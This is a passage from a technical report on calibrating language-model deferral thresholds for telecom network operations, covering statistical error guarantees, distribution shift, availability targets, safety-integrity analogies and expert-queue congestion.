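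The printed values of ε (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) are a weak point because the variance of ten ratings between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.28. Every question passes the small model's uncertainty test when ε is 0.5 or higher, and nearly every question does at 0.25. At 0, no question can pass at either model. With ten prompts, the cloud model would therefore hardly ever answer. An operator copying the design would need smaller steps near zero.

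### Results on telecom questions

The main experiments used TeleQnA, the 10,000 multiple-choice questions that Saenko and colleagues also used. Hou and colleagues chose Qwen2-1.5B as the small model and Qwen2-7B as the cloud model, both open models from Alibaba. They set a 30% limit with 95% assurance, chose the thresholds on 100 questions and tested them on 1,000 others. They repeated this 200 times.

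Neither model met the requirement alone. The cloud model was wrong about 30% of the time. A plain search for the cheapest pair of thresholds whose observed error rate was within the limit needed more than 200 calibration cases to start meeting the limit. With only ten, its error rate reached about 40%. Giving the search more thresholds to choose from made it worse, as expected, because more pairs could then meet the limit by chance.

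The tested thresholds met the limit, and they cost less than the thresholds Hou and colleagues got by applying the Bonferroni correction to all 500 pairs. Scores from the model's internals led to fewer errors than scores from ten prompts. In another experiment, the error limit was 25% and the cloud model was Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it answers. Allowing it more reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 71.6%. As the allowance grew, the cascade made slightly fewer errors at slightly higher cost, and it stayed within the limit throughout.

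### What 100 calibration cases can show

In the default setting, with 100 cases, five chains and 95% assurance, a pair of thresholds needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. For a 30% limit that means

exp(−2 × 100 × (0.3 − R̂)²) ≤ 0.01

which works out as 0.3 − R̂ ≥ 0.152. The observed error rate can therefore be at most about 14.8%, or 14 errors in 100 cases. With the correction for all 500 pairs, it could be only 8 errors, which explains the higher cost of that method.

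No pair can pass at a 10% limit, because even with no errors the p-value is 0.135, far above the 0.01 cutoff. Even the policy of sending every question to an expert fails, although the experts are right by definition. The operator would need 231 error-free calibration cases before any pair could pass.

Hou and colleagues state that the tested thresholds meet the requirement for any amount of calibration data and for every limit from 10% to 70%. But with ten cases and a 30% limit, or 100 cases and a 10% limit, the method can meet it only by sending every case to experts. They also report savings on a second set of telecom questions, ORAN-Bench-13K, with a 15% limit and otherwise the same settings. At those settings, even a perfect result on 100 cases has a p-value of 0.011, which is slightly too high for any threshold to pass, so there could be no savings. The experiment presumably used more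 cases or fewer chains.

Much of this strictness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any loss between 0 and 1. When each outcome is either right or wrong, the exact calculation from the five-threshold example is also valid and is less strict.

| Limit | Most errors allowed in 100 cases, Hoeffding | Most errors allowed, exact | Cases needed if there are no errors, Hoeffding | Cases needed, exact |
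|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 19 | 26 | 13 |
| 15% | Nothing passes | 6 | 103 | 29 |
| 10% | Nothing passes | 3 | 231 | 44 |

An operator could use the exact p-value in step 3 and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Smaller steps in ε would also be feasible, since using fifty chains instead of five would only reduce the number of allowed errors from 14 to 11 under Hoeffding's formula.

A real system makes some errors, so it needs more cases than the last two columns suggest. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many automated cases an operator would need to have an 80% chance of proving that a system meets a 10% limit, with 95% assurance. If the true error rate is 5%, the answer is 179. If the operator wants guarantees for 50 types of case at once, it is 450 for each type. And if the true rate is 9%, each type needs 13,407, because a rate so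 close to the limit is hard to tell apart from one above it. (Limits suited to rare, serious failures need far more cases still.)

### Overall errors and automated errors

The cascade's guarantee bounds the overall error rate, in which every deferred case counts as right. The limit on the automated error rate is much looser:

highest automated error rate = α ÷ coverage

| Coverage | Automated error rate allowed by a 30% overall limit |
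|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% or less | 100% |

If the system defers half its questions, 60% of the answers it gives without review can be wrong. An engineer who receives one of those wrong answers isn't helped by a colleague's correct answer to a different question.

Even random deferral can satisfy the guarantee. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and half its questions go to experts at random, the overall error rate falls to 15%, but the automated answers are no more reliable than before.

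The assumption that experts are always right is also doubtful for these questions. For *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023), one copy of GPT-3.5 wrote questions from telecom documents, and a second copy had to pick the same answer without seeing it. Human experts then checked the remaining questions in two rounds. Thirty telecom professionals each answered ten questions from memory. The professionals scored 64.86%, and GPT-4 scored 74.91%.

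In Hou and colleagues' experiments, no person answered the deferred questions. If the experts were as accurate as those professionals and half the questions went to them, their mistakes would add 17.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, raising a system at its 30% limit to 47.5%. That forecast is too pessimistic, since working engineers can look things up and would mostly answer questions in their own specialty. But Qwen2-7B gets about 70% of questions right, so deferring to someone who works from memory could make the results worse.

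Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee a limit on the automated error rate in image recognition by computing the p-value from only the cases that the system answers. In the telecom cascade, if 50 of the 100 calibration cases were automated, the exact test would allow 7 wrong answers among them. Hou and colleagues' version would allow 14, or 28% of the automated answers. The thresholds are harder to put in order for testing, because the automated error rate can rise when the threshold does, and because a very strict threshold leaves too few answers to test. A chain of tests may then stop early, which reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answered cases.

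*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) bounds the automated error rate for two models used in sequence. Its rule accepts a pair of thresholds if the number of wrong answers on the calibration set, plus one, is no more than the error limit α times the number of accepted answers. On common-sense questions with a 5% limit, Qwen2.5-3B alone could answer 20.3% of the questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 33.9%. The two thresholds have to be set together, because the combined system didn't reliably stay within 5% when the researchers calibrated each model separately with its own 5% limit.

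This rule allows more errors because its guarantee is weaker. For 50 automated answers and a 30% limit, it allows 14 errors, twice as many as the exact test. The error rate stays within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, it can exceed the limit for the set actually drawn. The 95% assurance is more useful to an operator with one calibration set and one network. With an exact test, that assurance moderately reduces the share of correct answers that can be automated. On trivia questions with a 5% limit, Wang and colleagues could keep 72% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers with their own rule and 62% with an exact test. With Hoeffding's inequality, they found no acceptable threshold for that model or for three of the other seven.

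### The costs in the experiments

The cascade's savings depend on what its answers cost. Hou and colleagues set the cost of an answer at 1.5 for the small model and 7 for the cloud model, based on their parameter counts in billions, and at 10 for a human expert. A human answer therefore costs only 1.4 times as much as a cloud answer, which doesn't fit their assumption that people cost far more. The cost of an engineer's time for one diagnosis would cover a very large number of calls to a 7-billion-parameter model.

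The ten-prompt version multiplies the two model costs by ten, to 15 and 70, but leaves the human cost at 10. A person then costs less than either model, so no cascade could be cheaper than asking a person every question. The reported savings over human-only answers can therefore apply only to the version that uses the model's internals.

The cost formula also counts only the model or expert that gives the final answer, although a question may have passed through one or two models before reaching an expert.

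| Path of the question | Cost counted | Cost with earlier steps included |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Small model, then cloud model answers | 7 | 8.5 |
| Small model, then expert answers | 10 | 11.5 |
| Small model, cloud model, then expert answers | 10 | 18.5 |

The cost calculation leaves out some steps, so trying the cloud model before an expert can never appear to lose money. When every step is counted, it saves money only if the system accepts the cloud model's answer more than 70% of the time. The search for the cheapest thresholds may therefore send too many questions to the cloud.

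These problems affect the reported savings but not the error guarantee, and they would shrink at realistic prices. If an expert's answer costs $50 and a model's costs a few cents, the omitted steps hardly matter. A cloud answer would also save nearly the whole $50, whereas in the experiments it saves only three units in ten.

### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases are random draws from the same source as the calibration cases. In a telephone network they often aren't, for example because an operator has bought equipment from a new supplier or a software release has changed the right answer to an old question. A new version of the language model has a similar effect, because its scores and mistakes are different.

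Hou and colleagues offer a correction based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new conditions give to any event. One such event is a wrong outcome, so the error rate can't rise by more than this distance. If the distance is known, the operator can subtract it from the limit and test against what remains:

corrected limit = α − distance

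With 100 calibration cases and a 30% limit, the room for error disappears quickly.

| Distance | Corrected limit | Most errors allowed in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.15 | 15% | Nothing passes |
| 0.30 | 0% | Nothing passes, with any number of cases |

More calibration cases help only while the distance is smaller than the limit. Once the distance reaches the limit, the corrected limit is zero, and no amount of data can prove that a system which answers questions never makes a mistake. Suppose that three in ten questions now concern a new supplier's equipment, which the calibration set doesn't cover. The distance is at least 0.30, because the share of these questions has risen from zero to 30%. The calibration set can't rule out that the system would answer all of them wrongly, so the method sends every question to experts. A good uncertainty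 score might pick out the unfamiliar questions and defer them, but the old cases contain no evidence that it would.

The distance is also hard to measure because it has to cover the correct answers as well as the questions, since the same question may now have a different answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* uses a less demanding quantity, the largest rise in the error rate at any threshold, but measuring that also requires correct answers to new questions. An operator with enough of these answers can recalibrate from scratch and skip the correction.

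Guarantees sometimes hold when the data change. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on texts from one group of chatbots and tested them on texts from another, and the judges still met the target in more than 90% of runs. This change was mild because the task and the kind of conversation stayed the same. A shift to harder questions caused more failures. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, the error rate under a single threshold for all questions exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials after such a shift. Separate thresholds for groups of questions kept the error rate at or near the limit, but in a related comparison, splitting questions by subject and difficulty cut the share that the system answered from 85% to 48%.

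If the mix of cases has changed but nothing else has, an operator can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Priye and colleagues tried this on software that sorts customers' requests, with a target of 90% accuracy among the automated cases. When 30% of requests were of a kind the software didn't handle, accuracy under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the software then automated only 45.5% of requests. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) says that large weights may require larger calibration sets, because a few cases then have a large influence.

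Reweighting can't help when the questions look the same but the right answers have changed. When Priye and colleagues tested this situation, recalibrating on fresh answers roughly halved coverage after a 5% change, and after a 10% change the recalibrated software handled nothing. With 2,000 checked cases, monitoring caught a smaller change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time, so customers could receive many wrong answers before anyone noticed.

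An operator can prepare for some of these changes in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends testing thresholds separately on ordinary cases and on deliberately different ones, then using the stricter threshold. A telecom operator could use faults from the newest supplier or the latest software release as the different cases, keeping them separate so that thousands of routine cases don't hide them. The operator would also need to recalibrate whenever it changed the model or the prompts, even if the new model scored higher on every benchmark.

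## What do telecom reliability requirements imply for the threshold?

The methods in the previous section keep errors below a limit, but the operator has to supply the limit. Operators already work to availability targets such as "five nines" (99.999%, or about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year), which measure the service customers receive. Requiring 99.999% accuracy from the model would be a mistake, because a wrong decision can interrupt that service for hours or not at all. To turn an availability target into an error limit, an operator needs estimates of how often a wrong change causes an outage, how long the outage lasts and how many users it reaches.

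### What the standards measure

3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, distinguishes reliability from availability, though the two are easy to confuse. Its *Reliability KPI* defines reliability as the percentage of sent packets that arrive within the time the service needs. Availability concerns whether the service works at all. Under 3GPP's *Performance requirements for rail-bound mass transit*, a service is unavailable when an expected message fails to arrive within a set time. That time is at least the maximum allowed delay plus the "survival time", which is how long the application can carry on without the message.

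3GPP's *Performance requirements* for 5G gives both measures for the radio links between roadside equipment, such as traffic-light controllers, and a control centre.

| Service | Measure | Target | What the target allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside links | Reliability | 99.999% | 1 packet in 100,000 late or lost |
| Roadside links | Availability | 99.9999% | 32 seconds of downtime a year |
| Medical monitoring | Availability | Above 99.9999% | Less than 32 seconds a year |
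| Satellite access | Availability | At least 99.99% | 53 minutes a year |

The roadside links have a delay limit of 30 milliseconds and a survival time of 100 milliseconds, so the service counts as down only after at least 130 milliseconds without an expected message. One lost packet doesn't necessarily interrupt the service, so the availability target can be higher than the reliability target. According to a note, the roadside figures are "example values and not strict requirements".

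The packet target is an especially poor standard for decisions. A medical monitor that sends a message every 50 milliseconds, as in 3GPP's profile, sends 1.7 million a day, and at 99.999% reliability about 17 of them would be late or lost. The network can often resend a lost packet in time, and 3GPP counts resent packets towards the target. IETF's *5G RAW* (2020), an Internet-Draft, reports that 5G radio can deliver 99.999% of packets within a millisecond. But a wrong configuration can block every packet, including resent ones, and in a 30-minute outage the monitor would lose 36,000 messages in a row.

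For emergency calls, regulators specify protective measures more often than reliability percentages. Under the new US rules summarized in the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), companies that route or carry 911 calls must take "reasonable measures", which they can do by certifying safeguards such as automatic rerouting, backup power and physically separate monitoring. The order behind the guide, the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), requires operators of internet-based 911 networks to mitigate the risk of single points of failure, rather than eliminate every one as originally proposed.

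In the UK, Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024) refers to a licence-like condition that aims for "the fullest possible availability" and uninterrupted access to emergency services. Taken literally, "uninterrupted" means no downtime, which no error rate above zero can guarantee. Suppliers' marketing does use five nines for emergency-call networks, as in Consolidated Communications' *Next Generation 911* and Intrado's *Why Nationwide ESInets*, but a supplier's promise isn't a legal requirement.

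### From downtime to wrong changes

The translation multiplies five quantities:

expected downtime = changes a year × share of wrong changes reaching the network × chance that a wrong change causes an outage × length of the outage × share of users affected

Weighting downtime by the share of users affected matches how regulators measure outages. In its updated guidance, Ofcom asks providers to consider "user-hours lost", the number of customers affected times the duration, according to Comms Council UK's *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026). Gartner's *Telecommunications Resilience Analysis Benchmarks Report* (2024), written for the Canadian authorities, finds that outage-reporting thresholds in other countries typically use the same calculation.

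Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes a year, a wrong change has a 5% chance of causing an outage, and each outage lasts 30 minutes and affects everyone. These numbers are illustrative. A wrong change then causes 1.5 minutes of downtime on average. A five-nines budget of 5.26 minutes a year allows 3.5 wrong changes, or 3.5 in 10,000. If each outage affects only 1% of users, the same budget allows 350 wrong changes, or 3.5 in 100.

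Each row below changes one input in the stricter example.

| What changes | Wrong changes allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| Each outage reaches 1% of users | 3.5 in 100 |
| A wrong change has a 1% chance of causing an outage | 17.5 in 10,000 |
| The target is 99.99% | 35 in 10,000 |
| Other faults use 80% of the budget | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| Each outage lasts 12 hours | 1.5 in 100,000 |

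The last two rows are realistic possibilities. Storms, power cuts and broken cables use up the same budget, so an operator can't reserve all of it for the model's mistakes. Thirty minutes may also be optimistic. BCI's *Why Telecommunications Resilience Matters More Than Ever* (2026) reports that a software defect at Telstra in Australia took up to 12 hours to largely resolve.

The formula also gives only an average. With 3.5 wrong changes a year and a 5% chance of an outage from each, about one year in six has at least one outage, and a single outage uses nearly six years of the budget. An operator that has promised five nines in every calendar year would therefore break its promise in those years, even while meeting the target on average.

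A single error rate for all changes hides large differences between them. This invented example divides the 10,000 changes into three types:

| Type of change | Changes a year | Wrong | Chance of an outage if wrong | Length | Users affected | Expected downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust one cell | 9,000 | 5% | 2% | 30 min | 0.01% | 0.03 min |
| Reconfigure regional equipment | 950 | 1% | 10% | 60 min | 5% | 2.85 min |
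| Change the core | 50 | 1% | 30% | 120 min | 100% | 18 min |

Only 50 of the changes are to the core, but they account for 86% of the expected downtime. Even if the model never made a mistake on a cell, the total would still be almost 21 minutes. To limit downtime from the core to two minutes, the operator would have to reduce the error rate on core changes to about one in 900, while cell adjustments could be wrong far more than 5% of the time with little effect on availability. The operator therefore needs a separate limit for each type of change. Customers on a badly adjusted cell could still have slow service, which an availability target doesn't measure.

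### What the threshold can achieve

At the looser limit of 3.5 in 100, a confidence threshold is practical. If the system automates 80% of changes and engineers get one in 100 of the rest wrong, the error rate on automated changes can be as high as 4.1%. The operator can use the exact test from the previous section to look for a threshold that meets this limit on past cases.

The stricter limit of 3.5 in 10,000 is harder to meet. The overall error rate can't be lower than both the automated error rate and the reviewers' error rate. The next table uses the most generous assumption about automated changes, that they are never wrong, and the same reviewer error rate of 1 in 100.

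| Changes sent to the reviewer | Overall error rate | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 in 10,000 | 150 min |
| 50% | 50 in 10,000 | 75 min |
| 10% | 10 in 10,000 | 15 min |
| 3.5% | 3.5 in 10,000 | 5.25 min |

Even if every automated change is correct, the operator can send at most 3.5% of the work to this reviewer. If automated changes are wrong more than 3.5 times in 10,000, no threshold meets the limit, because a stricter threshold replaces the model's errors with the reviewer's and the total stays too high.

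The figures improve if the engineer checks a draft instead of deciding from scratch, because a wrong change then reaches the network only when the model makes a mistake and the engineer misses it. If the model is wrong in 5% of drafts and the engineer misses 1% of the wrong drafts, five wrong changes reach the network for every 10,000 drafts. That is still over the limit, though a somewhat better model would meet it. But the calculation assumes that the engineer catches 99% of the mistakes this particular model makes, including the plausible ones.

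### Testing, staged rollout and rollback

An operator whose engineers decide every change and err once in 100 starts with 150 minutes of expected downtime. To reach five nines, it has to cut that by a factor of almost 29, which it can do through the other terms in the formula. Tests stop wrong changes before they reach the network. A staged rollout, which starts with a small group of users, reduces the number affected, and rollback shortens the outage.

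Ofcom already expects most of this. In its guidance, it asks whether the operator has tested a change in a representative environment at full load, and whether the operator can avoid busy hours. It also expects tests to cover the methods for both making the change and backing out of it.

With some more invented figures, the reduction could look like this:

| Safeguard added | Assumed effect | Expected downtime a year |
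|---|---|---|
| Engineer's decision only | 1 change in 100 is wrong | 150 min |
| Test before deployment | Catches 70% of wrong changes | 45 min |
| Trial on 5% of users | Contains 80% of outages, and the rest reach everyone | 10.8 min |
| Automatic rollback | Ends 80% of outages after 5 minutes, and the rest last 30 | 3.6 min |

Together, these safeguards bring downtime within the budget, even though none is exceptionally good. They also allow the model and the engineers to make more errors. About 1.5 decisions in 100 can now be wrong before testing, instead of 3.5 in 10,000, and a threshold can meet that limit.

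A rollback is itself a change that can go wrong. Rausand points out in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that safety systems must also not act without cause. If the trigger fires wrongly on 1% of good changes, the network goes through about 100 needless rollbacks a year.

### How much evidence a rare failure needs

Under the rule of three, which Bracciale and colleagues use, a test needs about 300,000 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000. Even one error considerably raises the number of cases needed.

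| Errors found | To show fewer than 3.5 in 100 | To show fewer than 3.5 in 10,000 | To show fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 cases | 8,600 cases | 300,000 cases |
| 1 | 134 | 13,600 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 178 | 18,000 | 630,000 |

At 10,000 changes a year, collecting 300,000 cases would take 30 years. If each case took 50 minutes to check, about as long as experts needed for a diagnosis in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, one engineer would need roughly 150 working years to check them all. At its default settings, the cruder formula in Hou and colleagues' cascade would require nearly 19 million error-free cases just for the 3.5-in-10,000 limit.

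An operator could save checking time by counting outages instead of errors, but a network can run for a long time without an outage even when its error rate is too high. If only one wrong change in 20 causes an outage, showing that wrong changes stay below 3.5 in 10,000 would take about 171,000 changes without an outage, or 17 years.

The model won't stay the same for that long. If the operator replaces it every six months, each version makes about 5,000 changes. Even if all of them are right, the error rate could still be as high as six in 10,000, so the operator would retire each version before showing that it met the stricter limit. Rare types of change take even longer to test. In the three-type example, an operator that makes 50 core changes a year would need about 54 years without an error to show a rate below one in 900.

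The cases also have to be independent and representative. Repeating nearly the same adjustment on thousands of similar cells provides much less evidence than thousands of independent cases would, because one misunderstanding could make all of them wrong or none of them. Simulation can produce many varied cases quickly, but any error in the simulator affects them all.

Using several safeguards can reduce the testing needed to show a low miss rate, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Showing that a single safeguard misses fewer than one wrong change in 1,000 takes about 3,000 planted errors, all caught. Showing that each of three safeguards misses fewer than one in ten takes 29 planted errors for each, or 87 in total. Multiplying the three rates also gives one in 1,000, but those 87 tests don't show that the failures are independent.

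### How industrial safety and aviation divide a target

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants and railways. Engineers applying it first estimate how often an accident would happen without protection and decide what rate is tolerable. Then, as Rausand's lecture slides describe, they divide the required reduction in risk among electronic systems, other equipment such as relief valves, and separate measures such as fire walls.

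For a safety system that has to act at most once a year, the target is the chance that it fails when needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the target follows from the tolerable accident rate and the rate of dangerous situations:

allowed chance of failure = tolerable accidents a year ÷ dangerous situations a year

Suppose that pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every two years, and the tolerable rate is one accident in 10,000 years. The protections together may then fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 dangerous situations. If a relief valve fails one time in 100, the electronic system may fail at most one time in 50.

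The standard sorts these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the maximum failure rates, and the last column adds the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate each rate directly.

| Level | Most dangerous failures allowed | Tests without failure, 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
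| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

In a worked example from ABB, a failed steam control could rupture a distillation column and start a fire. Existing protections reduce the expected frequency of this accident to once in a million years. Adding a safety system that fails once in 100 demands reduces it to once in 100 million years. The whole plant can therefore meet an extremely demanding target without any single layer being extremely reliable.

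A human can be one of the layers. Rausand's list includes alarms with a defined operator response, and process engineers commonly assume such a response fails about one time in ten. A telephone network operator could make a similarly cautious assumption about the approving engineer until it has measurements.

A system that reviews 10,000 changes a year is in constant use, so the standard's hourly targets fit it better than the table above. The lowest safety level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, while the five-nines example allows a total outage about every six years. If losing all emergency calls counts as a dangerous failure, a network could meet its availability target and still fall short of the lowest safety level.

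Aviation also derives its failure limits from accident rates. When authorities developed the certification guidance for large aircraft, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The authorities set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each.

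Two features of the aviation rules are useful for networks. The first is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. For a core network, the equivalent would be that no single mistaken approval can cut off emergency calls, so something else, such as a second engineer or an automatic rollback, has to catch the mistake. The second is that the rules require more rigorous software development and checking as the possible consequences of an error get worse. They don't assign software a probability of failure, because software errors don't occur at random the way worn parts fail.

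A language model's mistakes, like software errors, can be systematic. Rausand calls a failure "systematic" if it follows from a definite cause and only a change to the design or procedures can remove it. A model that misreads a certain supplier's alarm will probably misread it again tomorrow. Its error rate therefore depends on how often that alarm occurs, and can jump when the operator buys more equipment from that supplier.

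Many industrial plants, such as chemical plants, can usually reach a safe state by shutting down, but shutting down a telephone network causes the outage that the protection is meant to prevent. The nearest equivalent is to revert to the last configuration that worked, which doesn't help if the rest of the network has changed.

### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers assumes that the layers fail independently. Rausand allows this only if someone demonstrates that a layer has no potential for a common-cause failure with any other layer in the calculation. Layers in a network often share causes of failure. The model, the simulator and the engineer may all rely on the same outdated inventory. A fault that appears only under full load can go undetected in both a laboratory test and a trial on 5% of users. A change that cuts the management connection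 causes an outage and blocks the rollback command.

In the earlier example, engineers let through 100 wrong changes a year, the test catches 70 of them, and the trial and the rollback each work in 80% of cases. If the failures are independent, expected downtime is 3.6 minutes. Suppose instead that the same 20 wrong changes defeat all three safeguards. The test catches 70 of the other 80, so each safeguard is as good as before when measured alone. But the 20 changes cause an average of one outage a year, which reaches everyone and lasts 30 minutes, so expected downtime rises to 30 minutes, almost six times the budget.

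The objection is a reason to distrust the calculated total, but not to drop the safeguards, which still prevent four-fifths of the original 150 minutes. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures, but it covers hardware, not how often an engineer will accept the same false assumption as the model.

Adding a safeguard that works differently can help more than improving an existing one. A confirmed commit, for example, runs on the equipment itself, so it can undo an unconfirmed change without a management connection. If it ended every outage after five minutes, including those from the 20 difficult changes, expected downtime would fall from 30 minutes to 5.1, just inside the budget. The engineer or the monitoring software would still have to notice each outage and withhold confirmation.

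An operator can also test the layers together by taking wrong changes that the model has proposed, putting them through the whole process on an emulated network, and recording which ones get past every safeguard. If none of 300 gets through, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 wrong changes of that kind would. This test doesn't assume that the layers are independent, but it doesn't cover mistakes that the model hasn't made yet.

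## What happens when experts are busy or the network cannot wait?

An engineer can catch a wrong change or stop a spreading fault only if they reach the case in time. The deferral threshold affects how long that takes, because each deferred case joins a queue and delays the cases behind it.

### A queue with one expert

Suppose that one expert clears 12 cases an hour on average, so a typical review takes five minutes. The average time from a case's arrival to its answer, in hours, is then

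1 ÷ (12 − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Expert busy | Average number of open cases | Average time to an answer | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% of the time | 1 | 10 min | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 5 | 30 min | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 60 min | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and that the expert takes cases in order of arrival. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time for waiting and review at ten cases an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. Delays in real networks can be longer than the table shows, because one fault can set off many alarms and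 the cases then arrive in bursts.

Going from ten cases an hour to eleven doubles the average time a case spends in the system, from 30 minutes to 60. If each open fault costs $10 a minute, the cost of delay rises from $3,000 to $6,600 an hour. The eleventh case's own hour accounts for $600 of that increase, and the other $3,000 comes from the ten other cases each taking half an hour longer. A threshold based on a fixed cost per review leaves out this delay to other cases. Hiring may help more than changing the threshold, since a second expert sharing the queue would cut the average time at eleven cases an hour to about six minutes.

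### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

In October 2026, a team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published a method that accounts for congestion in the threshold. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that receives at most one query per round. A language model answers the query with some level of confidence, and the system either uses the answer or sends the query to the experts' queue, which has limited room. The model assigns separate penalties to each wrong answer the system uses, each deferral, and each round a query spends in the queue.

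The best policy is Chow's rule with one more cost added:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review + cost of added congestion) ÷ cost of an error

The cost of added congestion is the expected increase in all future costs from having one more query in the queue.

To prove that this threshold never rises as the queue grows, Saketos and colleagues work backwards from the end of the run. Once no more queries can arrive, the experts only have to clear the queue. If they finish one query in a round with probability μ, then on average each query takes 1/μ rounds and the tenth in line waits ten times as long as the first. Each additional query therefore adds a larger penalty than the one before it. The proof then shows that if this is true in one round, it is also true in the round before, after allowing for the system's choices and the experts' work. Repeating that step covers the whole run.

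Their main experiments set the cost of an error at 1, a review at 0.25 and a round of waiting at 0.03, with μ = 0.35. For the last query of a run, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Queries already in the queue | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

Earlier in the run the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferral can also delay queries that haven't arrived yet.

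At the start, the system doesn't know how accurate the model is at each confidence level. The KTH algorithm, KL-PBD, learns this from the experts' answers:

1. Assume at first that the model is always wrong, at every confidence level.
2. When an expert finishes a query, record whether the model's answer was right and update the results for that confidence level.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate of accuracy for each level, which is the lowest accuracy that still fits the results reasonably well.
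4. Use the cautious estimates to calculate the threshold for the current queue length, working back from the end of the run.
5. Defer the new query if the cautious estimate for its confidence level is below the threshold and the queue has room.

In a run of 100,000 queries, if the model got nine of ten reviewed answers right at a given level, the cautious estimate of its accuracy there is only 15%. The estimate rises to 68% with 90 right out of 100, and to 84% with 900 out of 1,000. The algorithm therefore sends more queries to experts at levels where few answers have been reviewed, as long as the queue isn't too long.

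### What the experiments found

The team tested three small open Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the team measured its confidence by the share of answers that agreed. The main runs had 100,000 queries and a queue that held up to eight.

The results below show each method's extra loss with the largest model, compared with the best policy for someone who knew the model's accuracy at each level from the start. An extra loss of 100 is equivalent to 100 wrong answers.

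| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Cautious estimates, but ignores the queue unless it is full | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |
| Considers the queue, but treats agreement as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Considers the queue, but uses plain averages instead of cautious estimates | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |

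Ignoring the queue did the least damage on school mathematics, where the model was right 95% of the time and seldom needed an expert. Treating agreement as accuracy beat the basic KL-PBD on competition mathematics but failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

Considering the queue helps more when experts are slow. In shorter runs on the medical questions, KL-PBD's extra cost was 113 when the expert finished a query every round, compared with 158 for the corresponding method that ignored the queue. When the expert finished a query in only 20% of rounds, the extra cost was 66 for KL-PBD and 10,060 for the other method.

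Expert speed also had a large effect on accuracy. In one simulation, the model alone was right 68% of the time. The whole system was right 77% of the time when the expert finished a query in 20% of rounds, 89% when the expert finished one in 50% of rounds, and 99% when the expert finished one every round. An accuracy figure for a system that defers therefore means little without the number of queries and the experts' capacity.

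All these figures assume that experts are always right, because the datasets' correct answers stood in for human experts. With an expert who is right nine times in ten, each threshold in the last-query table would drop by ten percentage points. The expert's mistakes would also distort the algorithm's estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the expert is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they would agree on 86% of questions, so the algorithm would estimate the model's accuracy at 86%.

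For a network, a bigger problem is the assumption that the model's accuracy at each confidence level does not depend on the length of the queue. A storm or a faulty software release can fill the queue and produce faults that the model has never seen. The falling threshold would then let through more unreviewed answers just as they became less reliable. Fatigue could also make the experts less reliable.

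When the queue is full, the KTH system has to use the model's answer. That may be acceptable for exam questions, but an operator can't delete an optical channel on the model's answer alone just because the queue is full. For actions that always need a person's approval, the system needs a third option, which is to ignore the model's output and switch to a safe fallback.

### Learning only from the cases that experts see

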